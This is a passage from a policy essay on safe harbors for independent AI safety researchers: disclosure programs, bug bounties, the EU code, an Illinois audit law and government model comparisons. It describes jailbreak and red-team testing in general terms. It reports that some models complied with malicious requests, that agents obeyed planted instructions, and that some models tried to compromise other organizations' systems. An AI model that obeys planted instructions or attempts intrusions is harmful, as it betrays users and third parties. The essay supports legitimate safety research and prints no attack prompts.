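- If someone else sues them, it will take steps to make known that they acted in good faith.

The waiver would help the university group most, because its main legal problem is contract terms such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. Whether the waiver would lift a ban on publishing benchmarks is less clear, since it applies to "model research" and doesn't mention publication. The group could rely instead on the company's general promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers. That promise would give the group very little protection if the company could still sue over the paper.

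Under the technical half, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had penalized wrongly. It would also promise not to limit research for being against its own interests, which is the promise that most directly protects an adverse finding.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The figure of 180 is arguably not a vulnerability detail, so the group might be free to publish it before any prompts, but the draft doesn't settle this.

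The proposal covers any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, so it is much broader than a safe harbor for security research. But it can't protect anyone from prosecution. In certain countries, generating some kinds of images is a crime even for a red team, and only governments can change those laws.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power could read a university group's paper before deciding. Even if it always decided fairly, researchers couldn't count on that when they planned a study.

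Longpre and colleagues would instead protect anyone who follows published rules, and judge their conduct afterwards. In a dispute, the researcher would have to justify the work in court. This standard is fairer but expensive, and a student without a lawyer might still give in.

Developers can't wait for a court to decide what to do about an account when a stranger is using it to ask for bomb-making instructions. One solution is to let outside organizations approve researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would get its own API keys, choose who could use them and answer for any misuse. Meta had already given researchers access to its social media data through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues worried that companies would pick only a few partners and leave out their critics, so they wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program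 that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose the partners. But a university that has to answer for misuse may turn down the most provocative studies.

The alternative is to let researchers appeal a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers. The company would keep control of access but publish its criteria and explain its decisions. This would suit someone like Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, but it would be less useful for comparing models. Developer B might suspend the university group halfway through its test, then update the model before restoring the account a month later. The group would then have to start again.

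### What changed after the proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI in March 2024. They found evidence of an appeals process only at Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules. The existing legal safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful answers.

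OpenAI was a partial exception. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking companies for similar protection.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported in June 2024 that some companies supported a safe harbor but many legal teams were wary of it. Several companies had indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until the government required them to. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found that few companies actively protected third-party research.

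### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A safe harbor protects the tester but doesn't get the finding to the people who can act on it. Reaching them is especially hard when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper on this problem that makes three main recommendations.

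Testers would use a standard report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. For harmful outputs, they would also state how often relevant prompts produce them. The university group could enter its 18% there, whereas an ordinary software bug report has no obvious place for a rate.

Companies would accept reports about safety as well as security, let people submit them anonymously, and promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. Requiring evidence is better for researchers than "sole discretion" wording, which would let a company act on its opinion alone.

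The third recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected developer, hosting company and app maker. It would set a waiting period for sensitive flaws, handle requests for more time and eventually inform the public.

Part of this system now exists as a demonstration. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a website that prepares one report for many recipients and requires only six fields. They estimate that reporting the same flaw separately to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. When they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly.

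Neither the proposed center nor FLARE-AI solves the problem of cross-model evaluation. A center could tell Developer B and the rival lab about a jailbreak that works on both their models, and each could fix its own. But a comparative result such as "three times as often" isn't a flaw that either company can fix. The tester would still need a safe harbor from both companies.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

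On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. HackerOne sells flaw-reporting and testing services, so it would benefit if more companies invited outsiders to test their models. The table draws on both the announcement and HackerOne's guide for customers.

| Subject | What the framework provides | What it would mean for the university group |
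|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Good-faith testing of model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness | The 1,000 requests fit easily |
| Legal action | The company refrains from it | Developer B would promise not to sue over the test |
| Terms of service | "Limited exemptions" from restrictive terms | A ban on safety testing should no longer apply, but a ban on publishing benchmarks might |
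| Claims by others | The company supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized research | Useful support, but no guarantee of winning |
| Systems covered | Only AI systems the company owns or controls, within the program's existing scope | Developer B must have included its model |
| Good faith | The company shouldn't decide alone, and both sides should turn to accepted standards if they disagree | A fairer test, but with no named judge |
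| Timing | Protection applies by default, and the company can't remove it retroactively | Developer B couldn't withdraw it after seeing the result |

The limit on scope matters most in practice. HackerOne tells customers that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change what their programs cover, so a company could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks from its program. The framework also has no explicit technical safe harbor. Exempting researchers from the terms would remove the usual reason for a suspension, but Developer B could still close the account under a general right to end the service.

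It isn't clear that any major AI developer has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs as customers, but a company can be a customer without adopting the safe harbor. New HackerOne programs include its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default, whereas companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy from May 2026 has a blank entry for the AI safe harbor.

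### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it decides what counts as good faith "in our sole determination". The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which rules out the university group's entire study. It also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but it doesn't clearly extend its legal promise to those who do.

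Even within its scope, the policy fits evaluators badly. Its "sole purpose" rule excludes a doctoral student who wants to write a thesis as well as report a vulnerability. The policy also bars researchers from keeping any data they collect. That is sensible for a customer's files found by accident, but an evaluator cannot defend a score without the model's answers.

Researchers also have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling the public or a third party that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic says it supports publishing, but the policy sets no deadline for the confirmation, so the company could block publication by not replying. It does promise never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other vendors.

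OpenAI's rules cover more kinds of AI failure. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, and it pays for reports of AI agents that outsiders can hijack and of models that leak proprietary information about their reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope too, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This excludes an attack that works 18% of the time, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 users could expect to succeed with about 180 of them.

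OpenAI (2025) asks people who report security flaws not to share details while it works on a fix, and says it will then coordinate a publication date with them. In April 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's original bug bounty rules included a target of authorizing publication within 90 days. The 2025 policy has no such target and excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behavior.

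OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets it publish if the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. Outsiders who find flaws in OpenAI's models could reasonably ask for the same exceptions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2024 protection for academic safety research is still in force. OpenAI's main disclosure page contains no safe harbor and refers researchers to the rules of its bug bounty program. Because OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing," researchers probably shouldn't rely on the 2024 protection without asking the company first.

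### Programs that require silence

Anthropic and OpenAI both invite jailbreak research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but on strict terms, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Researchers must apply and sign an NDA. At Anthropic, they need express consent to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. It is unclear whether either agreement would let a researcher warn another company about a jailbreak that also worked on its model.

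Anthropic has a much more open channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. If they are right, Anthropic could offer similar terms for other subjects. The case for more secrecy about biological weapons is reasonable, but it doesn't justify permanently banning people from saying that a jailbreak existed.

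Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI and now SpaceXSI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to the same article. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks. Both would therefore benefit from better reporting channels, but anyone can check most of the rules they describe.

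They suggest that legal liability may be another reason for the silence. A company that records a report of a dangerous flaw creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which could help someone who later sues it for negligence.

The table compares how the main texts treat competitors, comparisons and publication.

| Text | A competitor as tester | A comparison between vendors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
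| 2024 proposal | Not excluded, if the research is in good faith and the public interest | Protected only for companies that adopt the text | Allowed, usually after 90 days for vulnerability details |
| 2025 proposal | Not addressed | Shared flaws go to all affected vendors, but rankings are not addressed | Planned, after a delay for sensitive flaws |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Not addressed | Protected only for companies that adopt the text | "Ethical disclosure" is protected, but the guide sets no deadline |
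| Anthropic's bug bounty policy | Not excluded, but the "sole purpose" rule is a serious obstacle | Model behavior is out of scope | Only after written confirmation |
| OpenAI's disclosure and bounty policies | Not addressed | Most model behavior is out of scope | On a date coordinated after a fix |

### Objections to safe harbors

One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals could pose as researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that hostile governments will look for flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules. This is a good answer for the legal half of the safe harbor, because someone who uses a model to build a bomb has broken the rules and gets no protection. The threat of a breach-of-contract suit probably wouldn't have deterred that person anyway.

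This answer is weaker for the technical half of the safe harbor. If Developer B closes suspicious accounts more slowly, some criminals will get more answers before it stops them. Approving researchers in advance reduces this risk, because Developer B would know which organization sent each request. Klyman and colleagues go too far in claiming that safety testing adds no risk at all, since a careless tester could leak working instructions.

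Developers could also worry about competitors who claim to be evaluating a model while copying it. The 2024 wording handles this fairly well because it lifts the terms only for the research. The rival lab could count Developer B's refusals but still couldn't train its own model on them. Developer B can't see what happens inside the lab, but the number of requests is a useful clue. The distillation campaigns Anthropic complained about involved millions of exchanges, while an evaluator can usually manage with a few thousand requests from an account in its own name.

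Researchers also have reason to doubt a voluntary promise, because the company can withdraw it. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time. The old version continues to govern vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed, but it doesn't protect a study in progress. In May, Anthropic closed an earlier disclosure program and moved its reports to the bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne's record shows its traditional safe harbor as applying to the old program, but the same entry for the bug bounty is blank, and researchers can't tell whether that is only a clerical matter.

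HackerOne's AI safe harbor is harder to abandon quietly, because a customer that has switched it on has to ask HackerOne to switch it off. US courts can also hold a company to a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. Klyman and colleagues wanted firmer protection for AI research, and asked Congress to write it into a bill on social media platforms.

A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it. If an image generator reproduces a film scene during a test, the developer can't stop the studio from suing the tester. The developer also can't make promises on behalf of a cloud company that resells its model. OpenAI makes this limit explicit for tests of MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and requires researchers to obey the terms of any third party involved. GitHub, which hosts software code, helps somewhat by promising in its safe harbor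 not to give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission.

### What the university group and the rival lab would gain

If Developer B and the rival lab had both adopted the 2024 proposal, the university group could get access through its university, test both models and report the results to both companies. Developer B couldn't close the account just because it disliked the finding. If only Developer B had adopted the proposal, the group would be protected for the 180 harmful answers from Developer B's model but not for the 60 from the rival lab's, and it needs both counts to write "three times as often". In a comparison of ten models, a single company that refused to join could force the group to leave out its model or take a legal risk.

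If both companies had adopted HackerOne's framework and included model behavior in their programs, they would have promised not to sue the group, but it could still lose its accounts. Under terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's current ones, the group would lack clear protection as soon as it sent its first request, and would have to rely on the companies' reluctance to sue.

The rival lab has a reasonable claim to protection under the 2024 proposal, which sets conditions on what testers do, whoever employs them. The lab would have to give Developer B notice, follow the rules and publish an honest account of how it chose the requests. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research is harder for the lab to meet, because the results must serve "primarily" to promote security or safety. If HackerOne applies the same test to AI research, a technical paper that gives Developer B enough detail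 to fix the problem might pass. A sales deck almost certainly wouldn't, so Developer B could still sue the lab for false advertising over a misleading chart.

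## Which rules would let sound findings be published?

A safe harbor protects a tester only from the company that offers it, but other rules could protect testers where it doesn't. Legislatures would have to pass some of these rules, companies or testers could adopt others on their own, and one would have governments run the comparison.

### A law against publication bans

A 2016 US law already voids many contract terms that forbid reviews, but it probably protects only individuals. Congress could extend the law to universities, nonprofits and companies by replacing "individual" with "person" in its definition of a form contract.

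The new text should also state that performance figures a customer measures itself are not the provider's confidential information. Otherwise, a clause like SpaceXSI's, which makes performance information confidential, might remain enforceable. The law should also treat a ban on benchmarking like a ban on publishing the results, or developers could copy Fireworks AI's clause and forbid the test instead.

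The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce the wider law as they do the present one. But they are unlikely to step in during the few weeks when a university is deciding whether to publish, so letting testers recover their legal fees when they are sued under a void clause would help more.

A developer can easily delete a clause, but it would then have to answer bad benchmarks, some of which would reach customers before anyone corrected them. Defamation and false-advertising law would still apply, so the change would not protect a competitor that published a misleading comparison in its advertising.

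The law's main weakness is that Developer B could sue the university group over its 1,000 requests for help with crimes instead of over its paper, and legislators could hardly void every rule against such requests. Developer B could also close the group's account, unless the law expressly treated that as a penalty for publishing. The law would therefore protect red teams much less than it would protect ordinary performance tests, such as those that Luma AI's and Cognition's terms bar from publication.

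### A research-use addendum

Red teams need permission for the test itself. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Brittany Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit independent research on breaching guardrails, despite its importance. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit bona fide research, including on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. It would be based on the academic licenses that universities already sign for commercial software and datasets.

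The proposal is one paragraph long and has no draft wording. It also doesn't name an enforcer or mention publication. A usable rule would have to let approved researchers elicit answers that the usage policy forbids, keep those answers as evidence, and publish the results without the provider's consent. Without the right to publish, a provider could permit the 1,000 requests and still object to publication of the figure of 180.

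The "ethical oversight" condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. University ethics boards mostly review research on people, so a board might say that sending 1,000 messages to an AI model is outside its remit. Freelancers have no board to ask. Requiring a named institution to take responsibility for the project would be simpler, though it would still exclude some freelancers.

A researcher could rely on the addendum as a defense in court, but no developer would have to adopt it. Universities, which buy many AI subscriptions, could refuse to sign contracts without it, and public funders could make a similar demand. The developer would have to pay staff to check applications and would find it somewhat harder to spot criminals posing as researchers. Without those staff, researchers' requests for permission could go unanswered. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's terms required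 the company's review for national security uses but did not link to a direct way to request it.

A rival lab could abuse the addendum by paying a friendly professor to do its competitive testing. Requiring the professor to disclose the funding and keeping the ban on training would remove most of the benefit. The lab itself would probably get nothing from the addendum, since academic licenses commonly exclude commercial use. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that companies may struggle to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as benchmarks within the terms, but their addendum doesn't clearly help companies do so.

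### Reciprocal permission between competitors

The database industry's reciprocal clause suits the rival lab better. It lets customers publish if they disclose their method and accept tests in return. An AI developer's version should add that counting and scoring a model's answers isn't building a competing product, though training on them still is.

A standard clause would be far easier to arrange than separate deals. Ten developers would have to negotiate 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, whereas each could adopt a standard clause by adding one paragraph to its terms.

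The clause is largely self-enforcing, because a rival lab that forbids Developer B to test its model loses its own permission to publish. The clause also needs to cover access, because Anthropic cut OpenAI off over a dispute about product development. It could require a developer that blocks a competitor's engineers to keep a separate, limited account open for evaluation.

A large developer would lose little by giving this permission, since competitors already publish its capability scores. Small developers have more to fear, because a company with 200 people testing models could publish a damaging report on a startup every week, and the startup might not have the staff to check even the first. The company would still have to disclose its method in each report, which would give outsiders a chance to check the findings.

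Two large developers that are permitted to criticize each other could also quietly choose not to. An express agreement to stay silent would risk breaking antitrust law, but nobody can force a company to publish. This is one reason to extend the permission to testers who have no product to offer in return. Those testers should only have to disclose their method.

### Notice and reply

Under a notice-and-reply rule, the tester sends the developer the result before publication, along with the model version, the settings, the scoring rule and enough of the requests to check the work. The notice gives a publication date. The tester publishes any reply from the developer with the finding, but the developer has no right to move the date or approve the text.

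Ten business days would be enough for a finding like the university group's, since at five minutes each, a person could judge all 180 harmful answers in 15 hours. A working jailbreak needs more than ten business days.

A developer's reply can correct the count for its own model and still distort the comparison with another model. Suppose Developer B reads its model's 180 answers and shows that 30 contain nothing useful to a criminal. If the group corrects only that count, the ratio between the two models' counts falls from 3 to 2.5. But if the same standard would remove 10 of the other model's 60 answers, the corrected counts are 150 and 50, and the ratio is still 3. The group should apply any change in the scoring rule to every model before it accepts the developer's figure.

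Journals and conferences could require this, evaluators could adopt it as policy, and a contract could include it in place of a right to approve publication, so no government has to enforce it. Developers would need a monitored address and someone who can rerun a test.

Besides closing the account or going to court, a developer could use the notice period to rush out a flattering study of its own, or send long objections just before the deadline. The tester can print late objections as part of the reply without moving the publication date. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of its files when it gives notice. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the hash, so the tester could later prove that it hadn't altered its results after hearing from Developer B.

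Testers can cheat as well, for example by sending a vague notice to an unread address just before the holidays. Counting the notice period in business days and requiring testers to use an address the developer has published would prevent most of this.

### Duties to let evaluators in

Lawmakers and governments have recently asked developers to admit outside evaluators, including in the EU's code of practice, an Illinois law and a White House accord. Of these three, only the EU code protects the evaluator's right to publish.

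**The EU code.** The safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) released in July, commits signatories to giving an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models. This access covers the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories also promise not to train on an evaluator's requests or the model's answers without permission, which would stop Developer B from teaching its model to refuse the 1,000 requests it had seen.

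The protection for publication is in the same measure. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
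- use findings to threaten anyone, though disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.

They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless more time is exceptionally necessary. The code's example is a finding whose publication would materially increase a systemic risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, which is long for a finding that is only a percentage but much better than the open-ended wait for written confirmation in Anthropic's disclosure policy.

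This is close to a legal and technical safe harbor combined, but few testers qualify. The promise covers evaluators the company admits under its own criteria. An unadmitted university group with an ordinary account probably can't rely on it, and a rival lab would have trouble qualifying as independent. The code's duty to provide access also concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most of the group's 1,000 requests for help with crimes would fall well below that level.

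The code also exempts a company from providing this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. A separate appendix requires companies to include outside evaluators in their own assessments, but it has a similar exemption and another for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. When an outside evaluator's report goes to the EU's AI Office, the code lets the evaluator keep control over publication only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, so an evaluator that has signed a strict NDA would still be bound by it.

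The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page about the code. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, but an evaluator who suffered retaliation would apparently have to complain to the AI Office, because the code gives evaluators no right to sue.

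From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

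The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can impose confidentiality, forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law's safety-framework and transparency requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor's report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The audit does not test how often the model answers harmful requests, though it might cover such a test if the developer's framework promised one.

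The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why where possible. The published material is useful to readers, but the developer controls publication, and the auditor gets no separate right to speak. The state's copies of unredacted reports and auditors' notes are exempt from public records requests.

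Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The law protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, but not outsiders who publish test results. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A university group that could show such a statement was false could take its evidence to the attorney general, but would publish at its own risk.

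On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that sets out four layers of control. The companies must monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether it works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these passages at length, and none of them mentions publication.

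The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could keep every promise in the accord without the public seeing the audit results.

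An earlier pledge gives some reason for doubt. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Stanford HAI called progress on that promise uneven. The new accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. If Congress enacts them, it could add a provision which the accord lacks, giving the auditor a right to publish its conclusions after a fixed period for redacting secrets.

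Access duties are the most expensive of these rules for developers, who have to pay auditors, keep unusually permissive versions of their models secure and assign staff to help outsiders. These duties are also easy to weaken. Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the company chooses its auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient even when its fee doesn't depend on the result.

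### Government institutes that publish comparisons

A government institute can run the comparison, and it has no model to sell. A law could require the institute to give every widely used model the same tests, publish the scores by name at fixed intervals, and remove only hazardous details and genuine secrets. The legislature would have to enforce this through hearings and budgets, because a ministry is unlikely to punish its own institute for failing to publish.

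The best-known and most disputed example is from September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI could download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not have stopped the tests by closing an account.

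Critics called the report political. Two months earlier, the Trump administration had directed CAISI in its AI plan to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, accused the agency of attacking DeepSeek instead of evaluating it neutrally. He has an interest in the reputation of open models, but the complaint about who chose the target is fair.

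That complaint doesn't make the numbers wrong. A gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by a few unlucky requests, and DeepSeek's weights are public, so others can repeat that half of the test. A better reason for caution is that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 run on their makers' servers, where extra filters may stop a request, whereas a downloaded model has only the safeguards from its training. The comparison may describe what users face, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model.

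The UK AI Security Institute has become more open about naming the models it tests. In May 2024 it published tests of five models, identified only by color names, and found all five highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but customers couldn't use the results to choose between them. By August 2026 it was naming Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its report on models that had tried to compromise other organizations' systems. The institute has less of a national champion to protect than CAISI does. But it relies on companies' cooperation for early access, and the British government has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the institute still has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

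Governments can also learn a lot about AI models while publishing little of it. In September 2026 a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release the framework US officials use to review new models before public release. It objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Trump has also said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). How useful the board would be to people outside government would depend on whether it had to publish its findings.

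A public institute would mainly need access and staff time from developers, and taxpayers would pay for the tests. The most likely abuse is that officials would test foreign models publicly and domestic ones privately. Requiring the same tests for all large models, on a schedule set in advance, would make that much harder.

### The rules applied to the example

In the table's hypothetical case, the university group and the rival lab each want to publish the finding that Developer B's model gave 180 harmful answers and the lab's model gave 60. The contracted evaluator has found the same 180 under an agreement with Developer B.

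| Rule | University group | Rival lab | Contracted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law against publication bans | May publish both counts, but may still be in breach for sending the requests | The same, and false-advertising law still applies | Little help, since it negotiated its agreement |
| Research-use addendum | May run the test, and may publish if the text covers publication | Probably excluded as a commercial user | Little help, since its own agreement governs |
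| Reciprocal permission | May publish if it discloses its method | May publish if Developer B may test the lab's model too | Helps only with tests of public models |
| Notice and reply | Publishes on a fixed date with Developer B's answer, but gains no immunity | The same, and the lab's choice of requests gets an early check | Strong, if its contract adopts the rule in place of approval |
| EU code | Protected only if Developer B admits it as an evaluator | Probably not independent enough | Protected from retaliation if admitted, but NDA duties remain |
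| Illinois law | No protection | No protection | Developer B publishes a redacted audit report, and can bind the auditor to silence |
| White House accord | No protection | No protection | Its report goes to the board, with no right to publish |
| Public institute | Can ask the institute to repeat the test | Gets a comparison that readers will trust more than its own | Can cite the institute's figure without using confidential information |

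No single rule covers all three cases. The university group needs permission to send its requests as well as the right to publish, so a law against bans together with a research addendum would help it most. The rival lab would benefit most from reciprocal permission. Replacing Developer B's right of approval with notice and reply would help the contracted evaluator more than any of the laws, as long as Developer B could still remove genuine secrets.

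Notice and reply is the easiest rule to start with because testers can adopt it immediately. It improves findings but provides no legal protection, so a tester who faces a hostile developer and has no lawyer would still need one of the other rules.

### What publishers owe in return

Rules that protect publication will also protect some careless and self-interested work unless publishers accept duties of their own. The EU code's reporting rules are a reasonable starting point for those duties, though they apply to developers. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how scores varied between versions and settings. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs.

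Five examples are too few for a public comparison. If 18% of a model's answers are harmful, the chance that five random ones are all harmless is 0.82^5, or about 37%. It is better to publish samples from each scoring category. If a faulty grader labelled 60 of the rival model's answers harmful when only 31 were, nearly half of those labels would be wrong, and a reader who checked 20 of the 60 answers would expect to find about ten mistakes.

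The publisher should give the exact model version, the dates, the system prompt, any tools or filters, and the number of attempts per request. It should release the requests themselves unless they are dangerous or needed for a retest. It should also report results for every wording it tried.

To judge a finding's uncertainty, readers need the raw counts, a range for each rate and any reported ratio, and an estimate of how often the grader was wrong. The publisher shouldn't put a difference in a headline if it disappears when someone reruns the test.

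Funding, free API credits, consulting work and shares in any of the companies can all be relevant interests, as can an agreement that let a developer read or cut the text. The university group should disclose credits from the rival lab even if the group paid for all its requests to Developer B's model.

The rival lab should give its own model and Developer B's the same number of attempts and the same kind of safeguards. If it spends three weeks refining its requests against Developer B's model and then runs the finished set once on its own model, the counts of 180 and 60 aren't comparable. Ideally, an outsider would choose the requests before anyone had tried them on either model. The lab should also commit to publishing the result if its own model does worse.

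The duty to share prompts does not cover prompts that would help someone cause serious harm. The group can publish the counts by category with masked examples, and give the full set of prompts to a university or public institute that can check the scoring. A developer shouldn't be able to classify a percentage as hazardous because it is embarrassing.

These duties shouldn't become new excuses for punishing testers. A student who forgets to report an error range should have to correct the paper, not face a lawsuit. But a rival lab that hides how it chose its requests should lose its protection.
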